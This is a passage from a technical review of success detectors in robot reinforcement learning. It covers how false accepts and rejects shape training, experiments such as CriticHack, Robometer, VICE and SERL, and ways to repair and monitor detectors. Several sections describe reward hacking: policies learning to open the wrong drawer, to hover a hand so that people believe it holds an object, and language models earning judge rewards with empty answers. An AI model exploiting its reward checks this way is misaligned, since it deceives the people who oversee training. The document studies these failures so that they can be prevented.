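| Accepts 10% of failures at random | 2,700 |

Both faulty detectors reduce the 2-point difference to 1.8 points. But the last one also produces about 98 false accepts per 1,000 episodes, and random variation in that number easily hides 20 extra successes. Near a success rate of 50%, the two kinds of error do about equal harm.

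In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) found this asymmetry when they randomly flipped rewards in a simple arm-reaching task. The policy learned the task even when they turned a very large share of the positive rewards negative, but its performance dropped sharply as they turned more negative rewards positive. They then designed a reward that is positive only if the robot's observation exactly matches the goal, so it has no false accepts. Exact matches almost never happen by themselves, so the software also relabels past attempts as if the robot had been aiming for the position it reached. With this reward, a policy learned to push a rope into a given shape.

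*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found that false accepts were more harmful than false rejects in experiments on agents learning to follow instructions.

In a later robot-learning experiment, *PAVE* (2026) flipped some of the success labels on a policy's own attempts before training on them, and performance fell moderately. The success rate on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, was 87.0% with the original labels, 83.8% with 10% of them flipped and 82.7% with 20% flipped. The training data also included unaltered demonstrations, which probably limited the damage. The paper warns that random flips do not test the separate risk of systematic errors in rare situations.

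Evidence from physical robots is harder to interpret. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), robots learned to look for an object that was initially out of view. The researchers flagged an episode as mislabelled if it earned a high reward early, when the object should still have been hidden. In one bookshelf task, they flagged 2.7% of episodes, and the trained robot searched successfully 92% of the time. In another, they flagged 68.8%, and the robot searched successfully 81% of the time. The lowest search success rate, 55%, came from a more complex task with only 12.8% of episodes flagged. Because the tasks differed in both difficulty and label quality, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the labelling errors.

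There are many more experiments on language models, which earn rewards for correct answers or working code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this work. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 76% without flips. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses at 20–30% noise and finds no safe threshold. These results suggest that a positive J doesn't guarantee that training will work. They don't show how much error a robotics team could accept, especially for a robot that rarely succeeds at first.

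### How false rejects steer a policy away from small objects

A detector that wrongly rejects one kind of object more than others can bias learning without accepting a single failure. Suppose a robot can pick up either tennis balls or buttons from a bin, and any object counts. It succeeds in 60% of its attempts at balls and 80% of its attempts at buttons. The image test rejects 5% of successful ball grasps and 60% of successful button grasps, because a dropped button changes few pixels. The measured success rates are then

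balls: 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%

buttons: 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%

The policy learns to choose the balls, although it is better at picking up buttons. Every episode that earns a reward is a real success, so this is not exploitation. But the robot's true success rate ends up at 60% when it could have been 80%.

If the bin contains only buttons, a time penalty can make the bias worse. QT-Opt's penalty subtracts 0.45 from the reward for a ten-step attempt. With a measured success rate of 32%, an attempt at a button earns 0.32 − 0.45 = −0.13 on average. Ending the episode immediately earns 0, so the policy would learn to give up. With correct labels, the attempt would earn 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35.

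These error rates are invented, but the QT-Opt team did warn that its image test might miss small objects. In a separate test, a robot had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects. It tended to take the large objects first, and its success rate fell from 88% over the first 10 attempts to 76% over all 30. The team attributed the late failures to small objects stuck in corners that the gripper could not reach. The policy could also have learned to prefer large objects from biased labels. To separate the two explanations, the team would need false-reject rates for each object in the training data, because an average would hide differences between objects.

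## Whether real robots learn to fool their success detectors

A detector that misses grasped buttons can make a policy favour tennis balls, but it rewards only real grasps. False accepts can do more harm, because the policy may learn to repeat the failures that earn a reward. Singh and colleagues warn of this for image classifiers, and so does *SERL* (2024), which describes a software package for training physical robots. Such warnings are much more common than measurements of the problem on physical robots.

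### What would show exploitation

We could conclude that a policy has learned to exploit its detector if failures that the detector counts as successes made up a larger share of its attempts after training than before, and a second policy, trained from the same starting point on true success, did not show the same rise.

Suppose a team trains a grasping policy on a gripper-closure check and trains a copy of it on labels from people who watch every attempt. People then judge 1,000 attempts from each policy:

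| | Before training | After training on the check | After training on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 200 | 500 | 600 |
| Failures that the check accepts | 20 | 250 | 30 |
| Failures that the check rejects | 780 | 250 | 370 |

Failed attempts that the check accepts as successes rise from 2% of all attempts to 25% when the check supplies the reward, but only to 3% when people supply it. Without the policy trained on people's rewards, the team couldn't have ruled out that any practice would have this effect, since a robot that reaches for objects more often will also pinch the rim of the bin more often.

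The team has to count the failures that the detector accepts as a share of all attempts. Their share of failures triples even in the policy trained on human labels, from 20 in 800 to 30 in 400, because practice removes the clumsiest failures first and leaves the near-misses, which the detector is more likely to accept.

The detector's surroundings also have to stay the same, because a rise in false accepts caused by a change in lighting would not show that the policy had learned to fool the detector. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the lighting around two kinds of real robot arm, and a fixed image classifier then agreed poorly with people's confirmations of success.

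### Reward "delusions" at DeepMind

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) contains an early report of exploitation on a physical robot. People at DeepMind watched recordings of a robot arm handling blocks and cloth, and for each one drew a curve showing how close the robot was to finishing the task at every moment. A network learned from these curves to score any moment of any recording. The team used it to score hundreds of hours of stored robot data, trained a policy on the scored data without moving the robot, then ran the policy on the real arm.

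Cabi and colleagues write that in the early rounds the policies "often exploit 'delusions'", unwanted behaviours that the network scored highly. When the team saw one, a person drew new curves for some of the episodes that contained it, and the team retrained the network and then the policy. They typically repeated this two or three times per task. Human judges found that the final policies lifted a green block in 80% of ordinary trials and stacked it on a red one in 60%.

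This is a first-hand account, and the word "often" suggests more than one odd case. But Cabi and colleagues don't say what the robot did, how many episodes were affected or whether the behaviours were already present before training. They also had no policy trained on a true reward for comparison.

That comparison would have been especially useful because the policies learned only from recordings. Even if every reward is correct, such a policy can go wrong by overestimating the results of actions that rarely appear in the recordings. The repair doesn't show whether the cause was wrong rewards or this overestimation, because each round added both corrected scores and recordings of what happened when the robot took those actions.

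### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

The best measurements come from CriticHack, in which Luo and colleagues tested the reward model Robometer on a robot told to open the middle drawer of several. They took a policy trained on demonstrations and trained it further in a simulator, where the upper drawer started partly open. Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt, and that estimate was the reward. In the control, the reward was how far the middle drawer had actually opened in the simulator. Each training run lasted 5,040 attempts.

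The team then ran the policies, with no further training, on a Franka Research 3 arm in front of a real cabinet with the same dimensions. An attempt was a success if the middle drawer opened by at least 6 cm. It was a wrong-drawer failure if the robot missed that target and pulled the upper drawer more than 2 cm beyond its starting position. Each row covers 120 trials, and the trained policies come from three training runs per reward:

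| Policy | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled with Robometer's reward and hardly changed with the true reward. The gap between the two trained groups is 14 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 25). Each of the three Robometer runs opened the wrong drawer more often (9, 11 and 9 times in 40 trials) than any of the true-reward runs (3, 5 and 4 times). Success rose too, so a team that tracked only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

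**Why training favoured the wrong drawer.** Training of this kind raises the average reward while keeping the policy close to its starting behaviour. A constant, β, sets how much it costs to move away. The ideal solution to this trade-off follows a simple rule:

$$\text{new frequency} \propto \text{old frequency} \times e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$$

The starting policy's results in the simulator show how the rule works. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. The average for all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With an illustrative β of 0.5, the rule gives:

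| Outcome | Old share | Average reward | Factor | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 61.9 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 47.8 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 98.6 | 47% |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 208.3. Simulated training actually produced 27% successes, 25% wrong-drawer failures and 48% other failures.

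For simplicity, the example gives every attempt the average score for its outcome. Luo and colleagues applied the rule to each attempt separately and fitted β to the increase in reward from training. They calculated that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. Over eight training runs, successes rose by 10.0 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.2 points. The rule is only approximate because it reweights what the policy already does, while training can also create new behaviour.

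A failure can therefore become more common without scoring higher than a success. If training is gentle, the failure's average reward only has to be higher than the average for all attempts. Harder training favours whatever scores highest. In one simulated experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that determined its movements. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

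Robometer's good overall accuracy at telling successes from failures hid the fault, because it came mostly from easy comparisons with attempts that had achieved very little. How training changes the policy depends instead on how Robometer scores a wrong-drawer failure relative to the average attempt.

Luo and colleagues traced the fault to how Robometer uses the instruction. Its score depends on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. When they rescored the same videos with the instruction to pick up a cup, the scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.60).

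Because the rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, a team can apply it before training. People label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and the team compares the average reward for each group. On video of the starting policy's 120 trials with the real arm, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 across all trials. The fault was therefore visible in real images too, although the first two averages come from only 10 wrong-drawer failures and 13 successes.

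In nine simulated studies, the check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would become more common. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. In one task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a second cube of nearly the same colour. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube had started in one of the two positions. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts when the wrong cube started in that position, and reduced them from 18% to zero when the cubes were swapped.

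The check requires 120 to 512 labelled attempts, a small fraction of a training run. But it covers only the kinds of failure that people have thought to define. Watching the highest-scoring failures of any kind would help to find the rest.

**Repairing the reward.** Luo and colleagues also removed the fault without using any labels. After each simulated attempt, the software copied the scene, moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and drew the eight frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its starting position, so the robot appeared to have achieved nothing. The average score for wrong-drawer failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The score for successes barely changed.

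On the real arm, policies trained with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and the right one in 18.3%, about the same as the policies trained on true completion. Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other drawer moved by more than 1 mm, made training fail. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 simulated successes, and after training with this rule it succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

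The repair needs a simulator. For a robot that trains on hardware, a team would have to edit the camera images instead, which could introduce new errors.

CriticHack's hardware trials meet both parts of the test for exploitation and show that an exploit learned in a simulator can persist on a real arm. They don't show that a robot would discover one through its own physical practice. The upper drawer was also partly open, which made it easy for the policy to make a mistake.

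### Training on the robot itself

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained policies directly on a Franka arm for about 40 minutes each. They compared two reward models, their own Robometer and RoboReward. RoboReward scores attempts from 1 to 5, and a 5 ended the episode as a success. The first task was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table.

During training, RoboReward labelled 51 attempts as successes, but only 6 of them were. In the other 45, the robot had often moved some other object. Robometer labelled 18 attempts as successes, all correctly. The policy succeeded in 20% of trials before training, 55% after training with RoboReward's rewards, and 85% after training with Robometer's.

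Almost nine in ten of RoboReward's success labels were false accepts, but this alone doesn't show that the policy learned to exploit the detector. The team would have had to count how often the policy moved the wrong object before and after training to tell whether it was learning to do so. The improvement to 55% doesn't rule this out, since successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together in CriticHack.

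The second task looks more like exploitation. The robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often gave full marks when the corn had landed near the pot, and the robot then went on to the lid. After training, the policy often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack. Its success rate was still 20%, compared with 70% for the policy trained with Robometer. But the starting policy already tended to miss the pot, and Liang and colleagues don't report how often the robot missed before and after training. Training may have taught the robot to miss, or may only have failed to correct an existing mistake.

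The policy trained with Robometer is a partial control, because Robometer made no false accepts on the bowl task. A run with human labels would have been a better control. It would have taken little extra work, since each run took 40 minutes and a person was already there to reset the scene.

RoboReward has also worked well on another robot, a WidowX arm. In *RoboReward* (2026), training with its rewards raised the arm's success rate from 5% to 50% at picking up and placing a toy monkey, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer, each over 20 trials. Comparison policies trained on human rewards did even better. But these results are success rates, so they can't show whether failures that the detector accepts as successes also became more common. In CriticHack's simulator, training on RoboReward raised wrong-drawer failures by about 12 points.

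The block-picking policy from Dong and colleagues clearly did not come to depend on a loophole in its reward. It could have earned the reward by closing the gripper on nothing and rising, but it picked up the block in all 30 final trials. By the rule of three, it could still be exploiting the loophole in up to 10% of its attempts.

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained two real robot arms to move objects from one bin to another. The reward was +1 for grasping an object, which the software inferred from a partly closed gripper, −1 for releasing it in the same bin and +10 for releasing it in the other bin. With two standard learning algorithms, one of the arms learned to pick up a ball and immediately drop it back in the same bin. With one of those algorithms, the other arm learned to do the same with a soft object. This looks like exploitation but isn't, because the rewards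 for grasping and releasing the object add up to zero.

The closure check was right each time, because the gripper was holding something. The problem was rewarding a step towards the goal. The penalty for dropping the object cancels that reward, so picking it up and dropping it yields almost no net reward, and Wu and colleagues suggest that these algorithms just needed more experience. A third algorithm, Dreamer, learned to move 2.5 balls a minute after eight hours with the same rewards.

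Some teams try to prevent exploitation before training starts by training the success detector on hard cases, which leaves the policy fewer mistakes to exploit. This may be one reason few cases of exploitation have been reported. For *PAKT* (2026), people deliberately steered a robot into near-misses, such as pushing a memory module only partway into its slot or touching the wrong slot, and used the images as examples of failure. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes collecting extra examples of false accepts and false rejects for some of its tasks.

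### False accepts that a policy could reach

A detector's mistake matters for training only if the policy can bring it about. *Checking the Checkers* draws this conclusion from experiments on language models, and it applies equally to robots. A scratched camera lens may cause false accepts, but no arm movement will produce more scratches. The failures below are possibilities that follow from how each check works:

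| Check | Failure that a policy could learn | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Finger position | Pinching the rim of the bin or a fold in its liner, or stopping the fingers halfway | Lifting the arm, then commanding the fingers to close again |
| Grip force | Squeezing the wall of the bin, or pressing the fingers against their own mechanical stop | Measuring after the lift and also reading finger position |
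| Suction pressure | Sealing the cup against the floor of the bin | Measuring after the lift |
| Touch | Pressing the fingertips against each other | Adding joint readings or an outside camera |
| Image subtraction | Leaving objects so unsteady that one rolls between the photographs | Waiting for the bin to settle before the first photograph |
| Scale under the bin | Knocking an object over the side | Putting a second scale where the object should end up |
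| Image classifier | Moving the wrong object, or hiding the goal behind the hand | Using several cameras and training on near-misses |

The scale and the touch sensor are the most worrying detectors, because fooling them is easier than doing the task. A robot can sweep an object out of a bin without grasping it, and the scale registers the same loss of weight as it would for a perfect pick. The three-fingered hand that James and colleagues tested could pass its touch check every time by closing hard without holding anything.

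Fooling the image subtraction test is harder than picking something up. The policy would have to leave a ball balanced on a pile so that it starts to roll several seconds later, after the arm has moved away and the camera has taken the first photograph. Even if this happened once by accident, it would be hard to repeat.

Image classifiers can be fooled in more ways than other detectors, because any scene that looks like success counts as success. Human judges can be fooled too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that people watching from that one angle believed it was holding the object. A single real camera would have the same blind spot.

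**How fast an exploit could grow.** The rule from CriticHack also applies to labels of 1 and 0. Every accepted attempt earns the same reward, so real successes and false accepts grow by the same factor. If a policy starts with 200 successes and 2 falsely accepted rim pinches per 1,000 attempts, the ratio stays at 100 to 1. If it starts with 2 of each, pinching makes up half of what it learns. A policy that often succeeds from the start, as the block-picking policy did, is much safer.

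A reward for speed can upset this balance. Under QT-Opt's penalty of 0.05 for every step before the last, a real grasp that takes ten steps earns 0.55. If the robot had used a closure check with the same penalty, a rim pinch that took five steps would have earned 0.80. With a β of 0.1, the rule multiplies the pinches by

$$e^{(0.80-0.55)/0.1} = e^{2.5} \approx 12$$

times as much as the real grasps. Two pinches for every 200 successes would become about 24. The penalty makes sense for honest attempts, but it also rewards the policy for finding the quickest way to pass the check.

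### Why the large grasping projects report no exploitation

The papers on the large grasping projects, including QT-Opt and the 14-robot project, don't report that any policy learned to exploit a closure check or an image subtraction test. The policies may have had little means of doing so, or nobody may have inspected the grasps that the checks accepted.

The first explanation is strong for QT-Opt. The policy controlled neither the arm nor the camera during the image test, and the only ways to fool the detector were harder than grasping an object. Real grasps were also common from the beginning, so the policy had plenty of reward from them to learn from.

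The second explanation also applies, because the team audited only rejected grasps. If accepted failures had risen from 0.1% to 2% of attempts over months of training, no published figure would have shown it.

Large-scale exploitation would have been obvious, however. In the bin-emptying test, about 23 of the robot's 30 attempts counted as successes. If many of those had been false, the bin would have stayed visibly full. The team also watched the robot closely enough to notice the toy octopus slipping.

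The case is weaker for the earlier project with 14 robots, because a grasp could count as a success on the finger reading alone, which is easier to fool than a pair of photographs. The robots improved greatly, but without an inspection of the accepted grasps, nobody knows how often the fingers had closed on something other than a loose object.

Even a careful inspection of one project would not show whether robots in other projects fool their detectors, because the same detector can be exploited in one training run and not in the next. *Checking the Checkers* reviews an experiment in which language models learned to earn rewards from an automatic judge by submitting empty answers. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. A robot project that takes months usually has only one run to report.

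The lack of reports of robots fooling image subtraction is probably mainly because they lacked the means, while for closure checks a lack of inspection probably matters more. Teams that kept their images could check quickly. At five seconds each, a person could inspect 300 accepted grasps from the first weeks of training and 300 from the last in about 50 minutes. Multiplying the share of failures in each sample by the acceptance rate at the time gives accepted failures as a share of all attempts. The team would need to train a second policy on true success only if that share had risen. For a project the size of QT-Opt, with 580,000 attempts, labelling every attempt by hand for that policy would take about 800 hours.

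## Repairing a detector and keeping it reliable during training

If an inspection reveals failed grasps that the detector accepted, the team can usually repair the detector rather than replace it. The first thing to try is a second sensor, because many robots already have one and it requires few human labels.

### Combining two sensors

Suppose two checks wrongly reject shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the successes and wrongly accept shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of the failures. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about the same episode is the product of the two rates. When either check is enough for a success label, the detector rejects a success only if both checks miss it:

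$$\text{false-reject rate} = m_1 m_2, \qquad \text{false-accept rate} = 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2) = f_1+f_2-f_1f_2$$

When both checks must agree, a failure gets through only if both accept it:

$$\text{false-reject rate} = m_1+m_2-m_1m_2, \qquad \text{false-accept rate} = f_1 f_2$$

As an example, take a finger-position check that misses 10% of successes and accepts 5% of failures, and an image subtraction test that misses 20% and accepts 2%. Early in training, 1,000 attempts might include 100 real successes:

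| Rule | False rejects | False accepts | Failures among accepted episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger position alone | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| Image subtraction alone | 20 | 18 | 18% |
| Either is enough | 2 | 62 | 39% |
| Both must agree | 28 | 1 | 1% |

For a reward, requiring both tests to pass is usually the better choice at this stage, because false accepts are the errors a policy can learn to repeat. Later, as more attempts succeed, requiring both rejects more good grasps and prevents fewer false accepts. If 900 of 1,000 attempts succeed, requiring both rejects 252 good grasps, while the image test alone would reject 180 and accept only 2 failures.

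The formulas fail if both checks have trouble with the same objects. Suppose a fifth of the successful grasps are of small objects such as screws. The finger check misses 40% of these grasps and 2.5% of the rest, while the image test misses 80% and 5%. The overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%. But both checks miss 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% of the small-object grasps, so a rule that accepts a pass from either check misses 6.5% of all successes, more than three times the 2% given by the formula. Requiring both checks to pass is worse for small objects, because only 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% of their successful grasps earn a reward.

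False accepts can share a cause too. If the robot is meant to pick up metal parts and lifts a wad of packing paper instead, the paper passes both checks because it holds the fingers apart and changes many pixels when it falls. If this happens in 1% of failed attempts, the combined check accepts at least 1% of failures, ten times the 0.1% expected if the checks' errors were independent. Training can then make the robot pick up the paper more often. Pairing either check with a scale would work better here, because the paper weighs almost nothing.

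Two checks can also cover different parts of a task. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a USB task counts as a success only if the connector is fully in its slot and the gripper has let go. A camera could check the first condition, and the gripper's position reading could check the second.

### Labelling the images with the highest scores

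A task like draping a cloth may have no second sensor to check the result. For such tasks, Singh and colleagues repaired an image classifier during training by asking a person for a small number of extra labels. At fixed intervals, the software picks the image with the highest predicted probability of success from those recorded since the last question. The person answers yes or no to whether it shows success, and the classifier trains on the answer.

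The more common approach is to ask about the images the classifier is least certain of, those with a probability near 0.5. The team tried this and did not get very good results. The aim was to remove false accepts, and a classifier can be uncertain about many images that don't affect the policy.

The reward in this project was the logarithm of the predicted probability p. Suppose the robot has to push a mug onto a coaster. The classifier gives 0.98 to an image of the mug just beside the coaster and 0.50 to one where the arm hides the mug. The rewards are log 0.98 ≈ −0.02 and log 0.50 ≈ −0.69, so training pushes the policy towards leaving the mug beside the coaster. Labelling the image of the hidden mug would improve the classifier's accuracy but would not correct the false accept of the mug beside the coaster. Labelling the highest-scoring image is useful even if it shows a real success,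 because successes are rare early in training.

A person can answer 50 questions in a few minutes, but has to be available for the whole run. The method also can't find false rejects. If the classifier gives a correctly placed mug a probability of 0.1, nobody is asked about it, so the team still has to check a sample of the rejected episodes.

Correcting a detector should also correct the rewards for old data. Singh and colleagues' software recalculates the reward each time it draws a stored image for training, so a corrected classifier also corrects the rewards for earlier attempts. If it had stored the original rewards, the old false accepts would have kept influencing the policy. DeepMind's repairs to its reward network likewise involved rescoring and retraining.

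### Using the policy's own images as failures

Fifty labels cover a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of images in a training run. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed VICE, a method that uses all the images without asking a person to label them. A person supplies only examples of success. The robot runs its policy, and the software labels all the resulting images as failures. The classifier learns to separate these images from the success examples, the policy trains on the classifier's new scores, and the cycle repeats.

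If the policy starts leaving the mug beside the coaster, images of that mistake accumulate among the failures. The detector then scores those images lower, and the policy has to try something else.

A simplified calculation shows why this works and where it goes wrong. Let s be how common an image is among the success examples and q how common it is among the policy's images. If training uses equal numbers from each group, the classifier's loss is lowest when it outputs

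$$p = \frac{s}{s+q}$$

For a mug beside the coaster, s is zero, so p is zero. Suppose a share w of the policy's images show real successes that look exactly like the examples. For these images, q is w times s, so p is 1/(1 + w). That is 0.99 when successes make up 1% of the policy's images, 0.67 at 50% and 0.5 at 100%. The score for a real success falls as the policy improves, though an ideal classifier would still score it above any failure.

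A real classifier may do worse, because it now has to give different labels to pictures of the same result, and those pictures may differ only in irrelevant ways. If the person photographed the success examples in the morning and the robot succeeds in the afternoon, the classifier can reduce its loss by learning to detect morning light. Every real success then gets a low score. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes this weakness in adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier the same way but starts from full demonstrations. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) found that labelling successful episodes as failures significantly hindered learning in experiments with simulated agents.

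The full version of VICE also accounts for how likely the policy was to choose each action. In theory, this lets the reward settle at the logarithm of the true probability of success. A network trained on few examples can still rely on the light.

Xu and Denil's remedy is to treat the policy's images as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If η is the share of successes in the mixture, the classifier's average loss on the real failures can be worked out without knowing which images they are:

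$$(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{failures}} = L_{\text{policy images}} - \eta\,L_{\text{success examples}}$$

Each L is the average loss when the images count as failures. The subtraction removes the part of the loss that comes from the policy's successes. But this requires an estimate of η, which rises as the robot learns.

They also use the idea to protect a reward model trained on human scores. A second classifier learns which images resemble the ones people scored, and the software sets the reward to zero for all others. This removes rewards for unfamiliar failures, but a valid new way of doing the task may also get no reward.

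### Three tasks on a real robot

Singh and colleagues combined VICE with their questions and called the result VICE-RAQ. Earlier versions of VICE needed thousands of success examples or more and millions of steps of robot experience. The team reduced the experience needed by drawing failures from everything the robot had stored, not only from its latest attempts. The questions reduced the number of examples needed, because each image a person confirms as a success joins the success examples. If the person says no, nothing changes, since VICE already treats the image as a failure. The confirmed successes probably also reduce the problem with the light, because they come from the robot's own attempts under current conditions.

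They tested the method on a Sawyer arm with a single camera. The robot had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and put a book in any of several empty slots on a shelf. For each task, people supplied 80 images of success. Each success rate comes from 10 trials:

| Task | Training time | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
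| Mug on coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book on shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The contrast between 0% and 100% on all three tasks is too large to be due to chance in the final trials. But ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, and the intermediate results may depend on luck in training. In simulation, where the team repeated each run five times, VICE alone and the questions alone each worked in some runs and failed in others.

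We would expect scores of 0% if the policies had learned to exploit the fixed classifier, which Singh and colleagues designed their method to prevent. But a policy can also score 0% because it never learned anything. If the classifier gives nearly the same score to every image the robot encounters, the policy has nothing to learn from. VICE alone also scored 0% on the mug task, although it is designed to remove false accepts. In the simulated door-opening task, even policies trained with the true success signal, which can't be exploited, failed in most runs.

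A smaller comparison in the same project comes closer to showing exploitation. For the cloth task, the team trained another policy on a reward that measured only how far the gripper was from its final position. The robot learned to move the gripper there in a straight line, which earned the reward but did not drape the cloth. No classifier was involved, and the distance was measured correctly, but the reward did not depend on where the cloth ended up.

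### From SERL to current systems

*SERL* provides three kinds of reward for physical robots: a hand-written rule, a fixed classifier trained on successes and failures, and VICE. Its main experiments used only the first two. The rule for inserting a part into a circuit board checked the gripper's position, on the assumption that the gripper held the part rigidly. Classifiers supplied the reward for routing a cable into a clip and for moving an object between two bins. Training took 20 minutes for the circuit board, 31 minutes for the cable and 105 minutes for the two policies that moved the object back and forth. The robot then succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on each task.

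So fixed classifiers can work, even though they scored 0% in the earlier project. A likely reason is that SERL started each task with 20 human demonstrations, so the policy could learn from real successes from the beginning and had less need to explore unfamiliar situations. The results don't show whether VICE would have done better.

Its successor, HIL-SERL, added human corrections. According to *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, an operator typically spends about five minutes collecting 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, not counting extra examples of detector errors. The detector generally reaches more than 95% accuracy before the robot starts training. During training, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck, often at first and less over time. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks, and every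 final policy had a success rate of 100%.

An accuracy of 95% is a weak requirement. If the test images have the same mix of 200 successes and 1,000 failures, a classifier that rejects everything is already 83% accurate. A classifier that is 95% accurate makes 60 errors, which could all be false accepts (6% of the failures) or all be false rejects (30% of the successes).

Errors on single images also add up over an episode. In many of these systems, the classifier checks an image at every step, and the first accepted image ends the episode with a reward. If the classifier wrongly accepts a share f of images and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accept in 150 steps is

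$$1-(1-f)^{150}$$

This is 14% if f is 0.1% and 78% if f is 1%. The real figures should be lower because consecutive images are similar, but an audit should measure errors per episode. Requiring several accepted images in a row would remove brief errors but add a short delay.

*PAKT*, a 2026 NVIDIA project on industrial assembly, trained each classifier on about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure, including the deliberate near-misses. It gave a reward only when the predicted probability of success exceeded 0.85. The team then froze the classifier, so a rise in the success rate can't come from a change in the classifier. However, any false accept that the policy finds will keep earning reward.

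In the Beijing project described in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, an operator used a foot pedal to correct the classifier's wrong labels, and the software retrained the classifier whenever new corrections came in. The team thought the usual alternative, collecting extra data with a random policy and adding hand-written rules, was too laborious. They did not compare the corrected classifier with a frozen one, so how much the corrections helped is unknown.

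**Adding failures to a general reward model.** A team that uses a ready-made model can also train it on failures from its own tasks. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested this with Robometer on a physical arm. They trained policies to remove a lid, pour from a cup and stack cups, and ran 20 trials per task. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with versions trained on added failures, depending on where the failures came from.

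Failures took the longest to collect when a person guided the arm by hand and then replayed the movement for the camera. Recording the policy's own attempts took roughly half as long per episode. Filming a person making the mistakes required no robot, and a simulated copy of the scene produced failures with almost no extra work once someone had built it. The hand-guided failures gave the best average, but with 60 trials per source, their lead over the sources that took the least effort could be due to chance.

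More examples did not always help. Robometer ranked test videos about as well with ten of the policy's own attempts per task as with five hand-guided examples, but with twenty attempts it did worse than with none. Training also ran longer with more data, so the cause could be either the extra examples or the extra training.

Training with the original Robometer reduced success on the cup task from 45% to 5%. The scene contained cups that were already stacked, and Robometer gave about half the full score before the robot had moved anything. Success fell even though a person supplied the final success label for every episode, so a correct final label doesn't protect a policy from misleading scores during the episode.

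Testing on stored videos would have given a warning, since the original Robometer did poorly on the cup task by both of the team's measures. For the other rewards, better test scores were only weakly related to better policies. A team can use such a test to reject a broken detector, but not to choose between two that look good.

**Reducing human help.** Watching a robot continuously takes a lot of operator time. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses when operators have to step in, for example when the policy keeps moving away from the object or gets stuck on an obstacle, and uses the results to automate the corrections. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions on real robots, with average success 8.6% higher than with earlier methods. But an operator who corrects movements can also notice false accepts, so if software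 takes over the corrections, the team has to schedule inspections to catch them.

### A monitoring routine

For every episode, the software should store the detector's raw reading or probability as well as the final 1 or 0, so that the team can later test a different threshold. It should also store the final images, including those from any camera that only the detector uses, along with the versions of the policy and detector, the object, the robot, the time and the average brightness of the image. If there is a second sensor, the software should log its result even if the reward doesn't use it.

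The log should also record the length of each episode and any human help. The Beijing team counted an episode as a success only if the robot finished it without assistance. If assisted episodes count as successes, the success rate partly reflects the operator's work.

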